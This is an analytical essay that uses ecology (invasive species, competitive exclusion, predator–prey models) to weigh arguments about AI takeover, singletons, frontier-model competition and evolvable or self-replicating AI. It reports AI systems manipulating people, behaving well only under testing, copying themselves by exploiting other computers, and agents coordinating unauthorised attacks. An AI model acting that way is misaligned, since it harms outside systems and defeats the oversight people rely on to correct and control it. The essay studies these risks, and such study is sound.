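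Much of this variety took a very long time to appear. Martinez-Gutierrez, Uyeda and Aylward (2023), in *A timeline of bacterial and archaeal diversification in the ocean*, found that most of the major groups of microbes in today's oceans moved there within the last 800 million years. Even anammox bacteria, which cannot grow in oxygen, seem to have evolved only after the atmosphere contained it. This is probably because they live by combining ammonium with nitrite, which had been scarce until then.

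## What ecological takeovers are said to show about AI

People who write about the future of AI appeal both to cases where displaced species survive elsewhere and to cases where they die out. Many of the bacteria that oxygen drove from the surface of the sea still live in mud and deep water, but the flycatcher that lived only on Guam is extinct. Some writers expect powerful AI systems to leave people and each other alone, as most species do. Others expect one newcomer to displace the rest.

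### The argument that most species leave each other alone

People who argue for coexistence are usually discussing artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as humans. They accept that such an AI may seek power and may be misaligned, meaning its goals differ from those its makers intended.

Its first premise is that powerful parties with conflicting goals seldom destroy each other in nature. Some cooperate, as when Ethiopian wolves walk among gelada monkeys without eating the young, apparently because the monkeys help them find rodents. Others avoid each other, as people and jellyfish do, because swimming away from jellyfish is easier than fighting them. Most are indifferent, as people are to plankton.

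The second premise is that greater capability does not change these odds. A technology that could wipe out jellyfish would probably also let a diver deal with the one jellyfish in the way, so extermination and avoidance would both become easier. Cooperation could become easier too. People can't hire ants to work in narrow spaces, mainly because they can't communicate with them, but an AI could talk to people. The conclusion drawn from this is that, without a reason to think capability favours destruction, we should expect the usual mix of mostly harmless outcomes.

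The first premise is about the number of relationships, but a species can have thousands of harmless relationships and still die out because of one. Guam's forest birds lived safely beside nearly everything on the island except the brown tree snake, which wiped out most of them. The second premise is also weak. If extermination and avoidance both come to require fewer resources, it is still unclear which will require less, and not knowing how the odds will change is a poor reason to think they will stay the same.

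An indifferent organism or system also becomes more dangerous as it does more. People clear rainforest without thinking about most of the insects in it, and cyanobacteria released oxygen only as waste. A more capable AI would presumably build more and use more energy, so it would be more likely to damage something people need, whatever its attitude to them.

### What AI needs from people

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay in Noema magazine, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues reject the idea that more intelligent species naturally eliminate less intelligent ones. They point out that plants diversified rapidly in the Late Devonian and changed the atmosphere, which probably contributed to the loss of three quarters of all species. Many of the lost species were presumably more intelligent than plants.

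They say that one species can drive another extinct by competing for its resources, by hunting or over-consuming it, or by altering its climate or habitat. They argue that none of these applies to AI "as it stands", because people supply its electricity and chips, it cannot physically hunt anyone, and its effect on the climate is up to us.

The Devonian example shows that intelligence does not decide these cases. This is hardly reassuring, because it also means that an AI could do enormous damage without being hostile or even very clever.

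Most of the argument rests on AI's dependence on people. Richards and colleagues compare this to our need for plants that make oxygen, and expect a superintelligent AI to protect what it relies on. They accept that this could change if mining, shipping, power stations, chip factories, data-centre construction and the supply chains between them were all automated. An AI might then decide that people were unnecessary.

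The predator–prey equations lead to a similar conclusion, because in them a predator can eliminate its prey only if it has enough other food. For AI, the other food would be automation that replaces human labour. The comparison is imperfect, because a predator can live on either food, whereas a data centre needs every step in its supply chain. A single step that only people could do might keep AI dependent on them for a long time. Still, needing some people would not mean needing all eight billion, and people have driven plant species extinct despite needing plants.

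Richards and colleagues also expect full automation to take a long time, and they think people could intervene at each major step. To intervene effectively, people would have to understand what they were seeing. On Guam, for example, officials noticed that birds were missing about twenty years before anyone showed that a snake was responsible.

A superintelligent AI might also manipulate people into building what it needs. To prepare for this, Richards and colleagues propose teaching people about AI and developing software like the tools that combat phishing. Those measures may well help against today's scams, but they seem much less likely to stop a system that is, by assumption, better than people at almost any intellectual task.

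### Whether lasting systems mislead us

Another reply is that the argument for coexistence suffers from survivorship bias. Most ecosystems we see today have lasted because their members reached some sort of balance, and we can no longer observe the communities that fell apart. The examples given of participants that never became part of the new balance are Guam's birds and Lake Victoria's cichlids, with a comparison to start-up companies, most of which also fail.

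This bias can be large. Suppose new communities form at a steady rate, and one in ten settles into a balance that lasts 1,000 years, while the rest lose most of their species after ten years. At any given time, about 92% of the communities that still have their original species will be balanced ones.

A community that has lost many species may also look stable. A visitor to Guam in the 1990s who didn't know its history would have found snakes and lizards living together in huge numbers, and might have cited the island as an example of coexistence.

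But Guam and Lake Victoria are also a selected sample, because they are famous for how much went wrong there. To judge how often newcomers take over, we need to count the ones that don't. By the tens rule, about one in a hundred introduced species becomes harmful, though the rates vary widely. Even fewer take over a community. Only about 1% of plots in Amazonia have a single species that makes up 60% of the trees.

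The Amazonian figure is weak evidence against the survivorship reply, because it describes forests that have already lasted. The figures for introduced species are better evidence, because they start from when the species arrived.

Even if each newcomer is unlikely to take over, a community that receives many of them can face a high risk of takeover. If each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance, a community that received a thousand newcomers would have a 63% chance of at least one takeover. The risk of one AI system taking over could add up in the same way if developers keep releasing new systems.

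Experiments with newly assembled groups of competitors avoid much of the survivorship problem. Grainger and colleagues found no stable coexistence between any of their nectar yeasts, though many of the results were statistically unclear and the yeasts shared one small, uniform habitat. New groups of similar competitors may therefore be quite likely to lose members, while a newcomer to a large and varied community usually fails. The survivorship reply weakens the case for expecting coexistence, but it does not show that collapse is likely.

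### Invasive species as a precedent

Some people cite invasive species as a precedent for an AI takeover. Their examples include rabbits in Australia, rats on oceanic islands and the brown tree snake on Guam. They say that in each case a small introduced population with a local advantage and fast reproduction came to dominate an ecosystem, and slower, less adaptable natives died out. They make the same point with human conquests, such as Pizarro's defeat of the Inca Empire with a few hundred Spaniards.

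The snake does not fit this description very well. It lays few eggs and took decades to spread across Guam. It could destroy the birds because they had few defences and because it could also eat lizards. If Guam is a guide, how fast an AI can copy itself may matter less than whether it has a source of support that does not depend on the people it harms.

These precedents show that a small start does not guarantee safety. But they are weak evidence of how likely a takeover is, because a list of successful invasions and conquests leaves out the failures, such as snakes that died in the cargo and expeditions that starved.

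### From a decisive lead to a singleton

The best-known argument that one AI would end up in charge relies more on technology than on biology. Bostrom argued that an agency could gain a decisive lead through a breakthrough in AI or in molecular nanotechnology (building machines from individual molecules), and then use that lead to stop others from catching up. With good enough surveillance and other security technology, the resulting singleton might last indefinitely.

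EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* defines the term as a position strong enough for complete world domination. Whether a position is strong enough always depends on the rivals of the time, so a weapon that could have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might achieve little today.

Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. He pointed to a long trend from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states, nations and international organisations. The trend is weak evidence for a takeover by one AI, since it could stop at a handful of large powers. It could also end in a singleton that nobody imposed by force, such as Bostrom's examples of a democratic world republic or a moral code that spreads because its followers treat each other better.

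The argument also needs a reason for the leader to use its advantage. The United States led in nuclear weapons after 1945, but the Cold War followed rather than American rule over the world. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* reports Bostrom's answer that an AI would be free of many of the constraints that hold people back. Few people would stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, because losing everything would hurt them more than a second fortune would help. An AI that wanted as much of something as possible might value the second half of the world's resources as highly as the first, in which case it would accept any odds better than even.

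People also cooperate because nobody can do everything alone. An AGI that could copy itself and run many robots might need partners less. And if attack is easier than defence, each AI has a reason to strike first, unless its rivals can reliably retaliate.

In a student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, Wu (2022) objects to several steps of Bostrom's argument. An AI with many goals might not find world domination the best way to serve them. The leader might not know about rivals working in secret. Even a breakthrough takes time to turn into power. Scientists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, but the first atomic bomb did not explode until July 1945. Wu thinks rivals could use such a delay to build defences, which usually takes less time than building the means to dominate.

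Wu also argues that physical limits would slow the leader and give others time to catch up. The 2016 version of the Go-playing program AlphaGo used more than 164,000 watts by Wu's estimate, compared with about 20 watts for its human opponent's brain. But energy needs slow the followers as well, so they help rivals catch up only if each further improvement takes more energy for the leader than for those behind.

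*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) responds to a similar objection, that progress will be gradual, that no project will out-innovate the rest of the world, and that coalitions will form against whoever leads. In its model, every project can use all published innovations as well as its own secret ones, so the project with the most secrets leads, even if everyone else together discovers far more.

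Suppose the world publishes 100 innovations a year, the leader keeps another 12 to itself and the runner-up keeps 10. After five years, the leader can use 560 innovations and the runner-up 550, but the runner-up will reach 560 about a month later. If the world published only 20 a year, the leader would be four months ahead. The size of the lead depends heavily on how much other projects publish and how well the leader keeps its secrets. Kokotajlo expects the lead to grow much faster if each innovation speeds up the search for the next one.

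Kokotajlo then estimates how long a lead would have to be. He argues that since the Industrial Revolution, the strongest country has on several occasions been powerful enough to defeat the entire world of 30 years earlier. If progress became 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between about four months and three years might be enough. Assuming that speedup, he gives at least a 30% chance that one project could gain a decisive advantage if it chose to. This estimate of the lead holds only if factories and armies speed up as much as research does, since a country 30 years ahead also has 30 years' worth of better equipment.

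Kokotajlo thinks coalitions to share AI research would be harder to organise than trade embargoes, because the research depends on a few talented people talking face to face. He adds that a successful coalition would count as just another project. Under that definition, the claim that one project could win still holds, but control by a broad alliance would be rather different from one AI taking over.

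### Competitive exclusion among self-improving AIs

ninjahawk, in *Godlike Causal Eventuality*, makes a stronger claim than Bostrom: "The universe doesn't end up with many gods." It ends up with one, which is whichever AI first crosses a critical threshold of capability. Bostrom's definition allows many singletons in the universe, provided they are too far apart to affect each other.

ninjahawk's self-published project combines existing ideas. It takes the singleton from Bostrom, an equation for self-improvement from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, and competitive exclusion from the Lotka–Volterra equations. It also uses Steve Omohundro's argument that AIs with very different goals would all seek resources. The project includes ten simulation scripts and lists 23 "confirmed findings". A simulation can confirm what follows from its equations, but not whether real AI systems obey them.

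A small invented model shows how much depends on the assumptions. Let an AI's capability x grow according to

dx/dt = xᵖ

where p measures how strongly capability speeds up further improvement. One AI starts at 1.1 and its rival at 1.

| Value of p | Leader's capability when the rival reaches 10 | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10.3 | Shrinks from 10% to 3% |
| 1 | 11 | Stays at 10% |
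| 2 | 110 | Grows to elevenfold |

The leader pulls further ahead only if p is greater than 1, so a modeller who chooses p = 2 is assuming that a small early lead will become enormous.

In the Lotka–Volterra equations, even a large lead in capability does not exclude a rival unless it changes the competition coefficients. The modeller must therefore also assume that a more capable AI takes more from its rivals relative to what it takes from itself. If that advantage can rise without limit, it will eventually pass Chesson's threshold of 1/ρ, provided the two AIs overlap even slightly. Together, these assumptions guarantee a single winner without any need for a simulation.

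Fixed coefficients are also a doubtful way to describe AIs that design their successors. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, argues that their evolution will differ radically from that of living things, whose mutations are random. A trailing AI might deliberately copy the leader, narrowing the gap but increasing the overlap, or move into work the leader neglects, reducing the overlap.

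### Whether people would persist among many AIs

The arguments above often mix two separate questions: whether several AIs would coexist and whether people would survive alongside them. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, describes the classic argument for catastrophe as three steps, from an intelligence explosion to superintelligence to lethal misalignment. The first two steps bear on whether one AI could dominate, and only the last is about what happens to people.

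All four combinations are possible.

| | People persist | People die out |
|---|---|---|
| One AI dominates | It protects people or tolerates them | It has no use for people, or gets rid of them |
| Many AIs coexist | They trade with people, or stop each other from harming them | They divide up what people need to live |

An AI might also destroy humanity without dominating anything, for example in an attack that destroys the AI too. Survival is also a low standard, because people could survive without controlling their own future. Some people who expect coexistence suggest that an AGI might keep humans much as humans keep domestic animals.

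Wu argues that people would be safer among many AIs than under one. If one AI tried to exterminate humanity, others might interfere to stop a rival from gaining an advantage. Wu quotes a Chinese proverb, "When the snipe and the clam fight, the fisherman gets the profit". Other AIs could also correct one that did harm while trying to help.

Any benefit people get from competition between AI systems depends on that competition continuing. Argentine ants displace native ants in California partly because their own nests there seldom fight each other, and peace among AIs could be bad for people in the same way. Kokotajlo points out that the European powers kept each other in check for much of the nineteenth century while dividing much of the rest of the world among themselves.

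The competition equations give another reason for doubt. Suppose one AI type, alone at an abundance of 1, slows human population growth with a coefficient of 0.6. People can still increase from low numbers, at 0.4 times their normal rate. Now add a second AI type that harms people equally but hardly competes with the first, so that each slows the other with a coefficient of 0.1. Both settle at an abundance of about 0.91, and the human growth rate falls to −0.09 times normal. The two AI types can coexist because they use different resources, but together they leave too little for the human population to sustain itself.

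If the two AIs instead compete strongly, with coefficients of 0.9, each settles at about 0.53 and the human population can still grow, at 0.37 times its normal rate. This result supports Wu's point about rivalry, though the model leaves out war between the AIs and anything useful they might do for people.

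## Whether AI competition meets the conditions for takeover

Whether one AI type could displace the rest depends partly on what counts as a type. The competitors could be companies such as OpenAI and Google, families of models such as GPT and Gemini, or running copies of a single model. If every company built its products on the same free model, there would be as many companies as before but only one model family. If one company always had the best model but replaced it every few months, the company would dominate even though none of its models lasted.

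| Competitor | What one would count | How it multiplies | What reduces its numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Revenue, users or chips | Sales and investment | Loss of customers or funding |
| Model family | Share of all AI use | New users and new versions | Users switching to another family |
| Running copy | Copies active at one time | Someone starts another copy, or perhaps a copy does | Shutdown, or no more money for computer time |

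### How often the lead changes hands

Under Chesson's condition, a competitor with even a small advantage can exclude a rival if their niches overlap almost completely. But the advantage has to last long enough for the rival to decline.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from more than 50 tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024 and was the first of 17 models to lead between then and June 2026. The median lead in that period lasted about seven weeks, and the longest lasted 98 days.

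Suppose people use two models equally, and then use of the better one starts to grow 5% a week faster than use of the other. Its share reaches 58% after seven weeks and 92% after about 50 weeks. If the lead passes to the other model after seven weeks, the first soon loses what it gained. Both can then persist, just as Hutchinson suggested that many plankton species coexist because conditions change before one can displace the rest.

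The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead among AI models has changed hands 17 times. Many of the new leaders replaced a model from the same company, so the count overstates how often the leading company changed. By Epoch AI's scores, OpenAI held first place for about nine tenths of the time between September 2024 and June 2026. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro led for two or three weeks in spring 2025, and later that year Gemini 3 Pro led for about three weeks.

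Some of the changes are also too small to mean much. ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had taken first place with a score of 161, one point ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. The table behind Epoch AI's analysis of leads has them in the opposite order, with GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.3 and Fable 5 at 161.0. Epoch AI recalculates old scores as new results come in, and each model's uncertainty range is about 158 to 170. Epoch AI says several leads would be longer if it counted only statistically significant changes.

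The count also depends on the index. Globaïa's *Interactive Artificial Intelligence Observatory* uses a different one, from the company Artificial Analysis, and counts 28 changes of record between early 2023 and September 2026.

OpenAI's long lead did not drive Google or Anthropic out of the market. A higher test score is only part of what ecologists would call competitive advantage, because customers also care about price, speed and whether a product works with the software they already use.

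### How far behind the others are

Epoch AI reports that the frontier of its index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, we can convert a gap in points into a rough number of months. The table uses its scores for one strong model from each of seven developers in June 2026.

| Developer | Model | Score | Points behind | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | 0 | 0 |
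| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | 0.3 | Less than 1 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | 6.2 | 5 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 154.6 | 6.7 | 6 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.2 | 8.1 | 7 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 152.7 | 8.6 | 7 |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 Beta | 148.9 | 12.4 | 11 |

GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download the numbers that make it work and run it on their own computers. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) compared the best open-weight models with the best closed ones, which people can use only through the developer or its partners. It found that the open models had lagged by an average of four months and 8 points since January 2026. The October 2025 estimate was three months.

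These figures are hard to reconcile. At 14 points a year, 8 points is about seven months of progress. Edwards and Emberson compare the gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Progress comes in jumps, so the lag depends on which releases one compares, and four to eight months seems a reasonable estimate. The true lag may be longer. Epoch AI warns that tuning a model for particular tests can make it look more capable than it is, and mentions some evidence that this is a problem with open-weight models.

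A model that is several months behind can still have users of its own. A hospital that will not send patient records to another company may prefer a weaker open-weight model that it can run itself, and a better closed model would then take few such users. *Paramecium bursaria* similarly survived alongside a competitor by feeding on yeast. But many customers have no such reason to accept a weaker model, and open-weight developers have to compete for them mainly on price.

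The danger of a lead of a few months depends on what the leader can do in that time. Kokotajlo's estimate that a few months might be enough assumes that progress speeds up about 100-fold. If everyone's research sped up by that much, a rival six months behind today would be only about two days behind, so his argument works only if the leader speeds up well before the others do.

### Copying a rival's advantage

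An AI company can acquire many of a rival's advantages by reading the rival's published methods, hiring its researchers, or training on its outputs, whereas a tree in mixed forest cannot acquire *Gilbertiodendron*'s heavy seeds.

Training on a rival's outputs is a form of distillation. A company sends the rival's model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. This copies behaviour without access to the rival's weights. It works only for abilities that the answers reveal, and the rival can make it harder by limiting who may use the model or by hiding its reasoning. A competitor doesn't need distillation to copy an open-weight model, because it can download the model and train it further.

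The nearest parallel in nature is horizontal gene transfer, in which bacteria pick up useful genes from other lineages. Stuff South Africa describes an argument that AI could go further than bacteria, because a language model might predict which function it lacks and then find code that provides it.

A simple equation shows how copying limits a lead:

dG/dt = a − cG

G is the gap between leader and follower in index points, a is how many more points a year the leader gains from its own research than the follower gains from its own, and c is the rate at which the follower closes the gap by copying. G settles at a/c. If open-weight developers discovered nothing themselves, a would be 14, and a steady gap of 8 points would mean that c is 1.75 a year, so copying alone would halve any gap in about five months. If they discovered half as much as the leader, a would be 7, and copying would take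 more than nine months to halve it. A steady gap therefore cannot show how much rivals copy and how much they discover independently.

The equation does show what could widen the gap. If the leader keeps its best models to itself and c falls by half, the gap doubles. If a keeps growing, the gap keeps growing too, however fast others copy.

Copying also makes competitors more alike. When companies use the same methods to sell similar products to the same customers, their niches overlap heavily. By Chesson's condition, a small remaining advantage in price or distribution could then be enough for one company to exclude the others. Grainger's yeasts are a reason for caution, since priority effects became more common as the yeasts became more equal.

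Copying may protect companies while reducing the number of model families. A company that drops its own model and adapts a rival's open one saves itself, but its own model family dies out. Some advantages are also hard to copy, including a large customer base and a contract for next year's chips.

### Using AI to build AI

*Gilbertiodendron* and cyanobacteria changed their surroundings in ways that harmed their competitors. A developer might do something similar if its models helped it build better models, which then helped even more.

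Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry discuss early examples of "evolvable AI" in a 2026 article in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, and The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* describes several of them. AutoML-Zero started from basic mathematical operations and rediscovered some of the central ideas of machine learning. AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine write new code, test it and build on the changes that work. These systems still operate mostly in closed test environments under human oversight.

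*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) distinguishes three ways in which AI systems can improve. First, developers can select the best of several variants, a process the paper compares to natural selection. Second, later models can inherit improvements that earlier ones learned, as Lamarck thought animals inherit traits their parents acquired. Third, an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks with some independence) can decide for itself where to look for improvements. This third way could compound the most, because a better agent may also be better at choosing what to try next.

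Faster research widens a lead only if the leader speeds up more than its rivals. If every developer uses the same AI tools, all of them move faster and their order may not change. For example, if the tools that anyone can buy make research 50% faster and the leader's private tools make it 60% faster, a rival falls behind by about three weeks in a year. If the private tools make the leader's research three times as fast, the rival falls six months behind. So the growth of the lead depends largely on how much better a company's unreleased models are than those its rivals can use.

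The index shows no clear sign of a runaway process up to mid-2026. According to Epoch AI, the frontier rose faster after September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Since then it has risen in a straight line, whereas it would probably curve upwards if AI assistance were compounding strongly.

This is only moderate evidence. A point near the top of the index may be harder to gain than one lower down, so research could be speeding up even if the index rises in a straight line. The near tie between OpenAI and Anthropic in June 2026 is more relevant to takeover, because it shows that neither had used AI assistance to get far ahead of the other by then. It is weak evidence about what would happen if AI systems could do nearly all the research themselves.

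### Chips, electricity and capital

The leading developers all need advanced chips, electricity and investors' money, so their niches overlap a lot, however much their products differ.

Under Tilman's rule, when species in a lake compete for phosphate, the one that can live on the least wins. Something similar can happen when companies bid for a limited supply of chips, except that the winner is the company that can afford the highest price. Suppose company A earns $5 from an hour of a chip's time and company B earns $3. If A could earn that much from every chip, it would bid the price above $3 an hour, and B would have to stop buying chip time.

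But A's earnings per chip would probably fall as it grew, because it would serve its most profitable customers first. Once another hour of chip time earned A less than $3, it would leave the remaining chips to B. This is self-limitation, which a₁₁ represents in the two-species equations. New chips also keep arriving, and long contracts can prevent A from outbidding B. A company that designs its own chips, as Google does, competes less with the others for chips, though it still needs electricity and chip factories.

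A rich company might also buy chips to keep them from its rivals, or buy the rivals themselves, and it wouldn't need a better model to do either. A manufacturer or government that controlled the supply of chips could have similar power over all the developers at once.

Companies meet the condition of growth when rare if a newcomer can enter the market, and Epoch AI's table offers some evidence that one can. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which scored 149.7. OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150.0 eight months earlier with nearly seven times as many operations. xAI may have used about 50 times as many operations as DeepSeek to train Grok 4, which scored 147.1. The figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative, but if they are roughly right, a late entrant can reach a recent level of capability with much less computing power than the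 pioneers needed.

However, a newcomer that reaches last year's level may still not earn back what it spent. If investors mostly fund companies that are already large, a newcomer could fail where an established company with the same model would survive, which would be a priority effect. Several large companies might then coexist for a long time without any new ones joining them.

### What could still limit the leader

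The natural enemies that Janzen and Connell described help keep forests diverse because they do the most harm to common tree species. A limit that affected every species equally would not do this. Likewise, a limit on AI systems would have to fall hardest on the most common ones to help keep them diverse.

Some limits would tighten as a company grew. Large customers may divide their work among several suppliers to avoid depending on any one of them. Competition authorities can block mergers and act against companies that abuse a dominant position. Governments may pay for a domestic model even if a foreign one is better, which helps the weaker model survive.

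Other limits could help the leader. A safety test that costs every developer $10 million a year would take 10% of the budget of a company that spends $100 million, but only 0.1% of the budget of one that spends $10 billion. The test may be well worth having, but it would not preserve competition.

An AI type could also escape the limits on its spread, as introduced plants do when they leave their diseases behind. A company might move its work to a country with weaker rules. The developer of an open-weight model loses most of its control over the model on the day of release. It can stop offering the model but cannot delete the copies other people have downloaded, so a version with a dangerous flaw could remain in use for years. A closed model is easier to withdraw, but one company then decides whether everyone else can use it.

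### Many products from a few models

The number of AI products can overstate the number of types. Epoch AI's table lists Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 from both Moonshot and the hosting company Fireworks, and DeepSeek-V3.2 from both DeepSeek and Fireworks. A customer who uses two hosts to guard against failure may therefore be relying on one model. In a *Microcystis* bloom, by contrast, many strains can look like one.

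Models from different developers may also resemble each other because they were built with similar data and methods, or trained on each other's outputs. *Expert Assessment* (2025), on the environmental risks of AI, warns of "propagation and correlation risks" when many applications depend on a few large models, datasets or design choices. Harm can then spread between systems that previously had no connection. The argument is conceptual, and the size of the risk depends on how similar the models are.

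One way to measure the similarity is to compare the models' mistakes. When two models both get a four-option question wrong, they should choose the same wrong answer a third of the time if they pick independently and each wrong answer is equally likely. A much higher rate suggests that they share a weakness but does not prove it, because a badly worded question can lead two unrelated models to the same wrong answer. Researchers would do better to compare this rate between pairs of models with known common ancestry and pairs without it.

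Models built from the same base model can inherit the same flaw and fail together. Suppose ten companies each have a model that fails in a certain kind of emergency 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten models fail at once is one in 10²⁰. If the models share an inherited flaw, the chance could be as high as one in a hundred, and competition between the companies would do little to prevent that failure.

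Similar models do not necessarily act together. Customers with opposite aims can use identical programs, and very different programs can cooperate. A world with one model family could still be multipolar if many people controlled the copies.

### Breeding AI and letting it evolve

Copies might themselves become competitors if they could multiply without people's help. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's PNAS article is mainly about this possibility. They define evolvable AI as AI that can undergo Darwinian evolution, which requires systems that copy themselves or are copied, pass on their traits, vary, and differ in how well they spread.

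Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, points out that an AI device can reproduce by transferring its algorithms to another device. Software can therefore use existing hardware instead of growing a new body as an organism must. An AI system can also pass on what it has learned, combine parts of several models, or design changes deliberately rather than relying on random mutation as bacteria do.

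Müller and his co-authors describe two ways in which AI might evolve. In the "breeder" scenario, people choose which versions to copy, as farmers choose cattle. In the "ecosystem" scenario, nobody chooses, and the versions that are good at gathering resources, avoiding deletion and making more copies become common.

They think even the breeder scenario could go wrong. Farmers select for traits such as milk or wool, which do not help an animal escape, but developers select for cognitive ability, which might help an AI system do so. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* reports their warning that, unless control over reproduction is perfect, selection will most strongly favor traits that help a system evade that control. Antibiotics favor resistant bacteria in the same way. If a test removes 990 of 1,000 harmful variants, the remaining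 ten are those the test cannot detect, and any copies people make of them may be just as hard to detect.

In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), the philosopher Maarten Boudry puts more weight on who does the selecting. He and Simon Friederich had argued that AI development is closer to domestication, because people with foresight choose the traits they want, which can include obedience and a lack of aggression. Even ruthless competition between companies need not favour selfish AI if customers prefer AI that does what they ask. But Boudry agrees that AIs reproducing without human supervision could be a grave danger.

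*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) argues that evaluators will have to judge complex systems by their behaviour, which makes rare but catastrophic failures hard to find. If a model fails disastrously once in a million uses, 10,000 tests have about a 1% chance of revealing the problem, but a billion uses would produce about a thousand failures. Boudry's domestication argument works only if developers can tell an obedient system from one that merely behaves well during tests.

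The two sides differ most over how near uncontrolled evolution is. According to The Brighter Side of News, the original article acknowledged that known agents could not fully replicate themselves and that people still maintain AI systems. The reply cites a 2025 experiment in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and a 2026 one in which they did so by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. Both can be true, because making one copy in an experiment is much easier than supporting a growing population, which needs hardware and electricity that someone else is probably paying for.

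Müller and colleagues also appeal to the precautionary principle, arguing that when experts disagree and the possible harm includes the collapse of society, people should prepare for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. This is a reason to act early, but it is not evidence that the worst outcome is likely.

Uncontrolled evolution also doesn't have to end with a single winner. In the 1990s, the ecologist Tom Ray's program Tierra let small pieces of software copy themselves and compete for memory and processor time. Parasites evolved that used other programs' copying instructions. Their hosts became resistant, and new parasites then exploited the first ones. Cooperative programs appeared, and cheats invaded them. Tierra suggests that freely evolving software could be hard to control while remaining diverse. But it was a tiny world designed by one person, and nothing in it could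 redesign itself on purpose.

### How a population of copies could start to grow

Even without evolution, a population of AI agents could expand if its members obtained computing resources and started more agents. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) models when this would happen. The model includes an agent as a new member only if it can help add more members, so a copied file that nobody runs does not count.

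Their basic condition is that a population grows when

κp > μ

Here p is the chance that an attempt to add agents succeeds, κ is the number of agents a success adds per existing member, and μ is the share of agents lost in the time an attempt takes. Agents are lost when they can no longer pay for computing or when someone detects them and shuts them down.

If agents work separately, p doesn't depend on how many there are, but if they cooperate, it can rise with their number. In an invented example, κ is 0.5 and μ is 0.05, so the population grows only if p is above 0.1. A small group that succeeds 4% of the time shrinks by 3% per attempt, while a large group of the same agents that succeeds 20% of the time grows by 5%. Ecologists call it a strong Allee effect when a population must exceed a certain size to grow. The minimum patch size that *Gilbertiodendron* may need to spread is a similar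 threshold.

People can prevent takeoff by keeping a group below the threshold, or by raising the threshold by finding and shutting down agents faster. In the example, raising the shutdown rate μ from 0.05 to 0.12 makes the large group shrink by 2% per attempt.

Crawley and Tanaka present the model as a toy and do not use it to forecast real populations. The model assumes that computers do not run short and that a large group is no easier to notice than a small one. Both assumptions probably make growth look easier than it would be. The model also contains only one population, so it cannot show whether one type of AI would displace another.

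AI agents have already cooperated with one another without having evolved in the wild. Crawley and Tanaka cite an incident in which OpenAI's agents set up a message board on the company's internal systems, shared the security weaknesses they had found, and coordinated unauthorised attacks on outside systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face.

Defenders can use AI too. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software flaws in June 2026, more than three and a half times the monthly record before the release of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find such flaws by itself. Anthropic had given partner organisations early access to the model to help them find and fix flaws. Each repaired flaw should lower p, though disclosure can help attackers until the repair reaches everyone's computers.

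Several researchers want developers and regulators to measure such risks more directly. Geist, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *The Ecology of AI Risk*, derive three indicators of AI risk from ecologists' models of populations and ecosystems. They offer these as illustrations of a method and discuss its limitations. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to assess whether the whole system around a model can evolve, as well as whether the model is capable or deceptive. They argue that the distinction between breeding and wild evolution will be hard to use in regulation until someone turns it into measurable thresholds.

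Crawley and Tanaka propose gradually increasing the number of agents in a controlled environment and measuring how their abilities change. Tests on a few agents cannot rule out growth in a larger group. The critical size may also fall as models improve, so developers would need to re-estimate it for each new generation.
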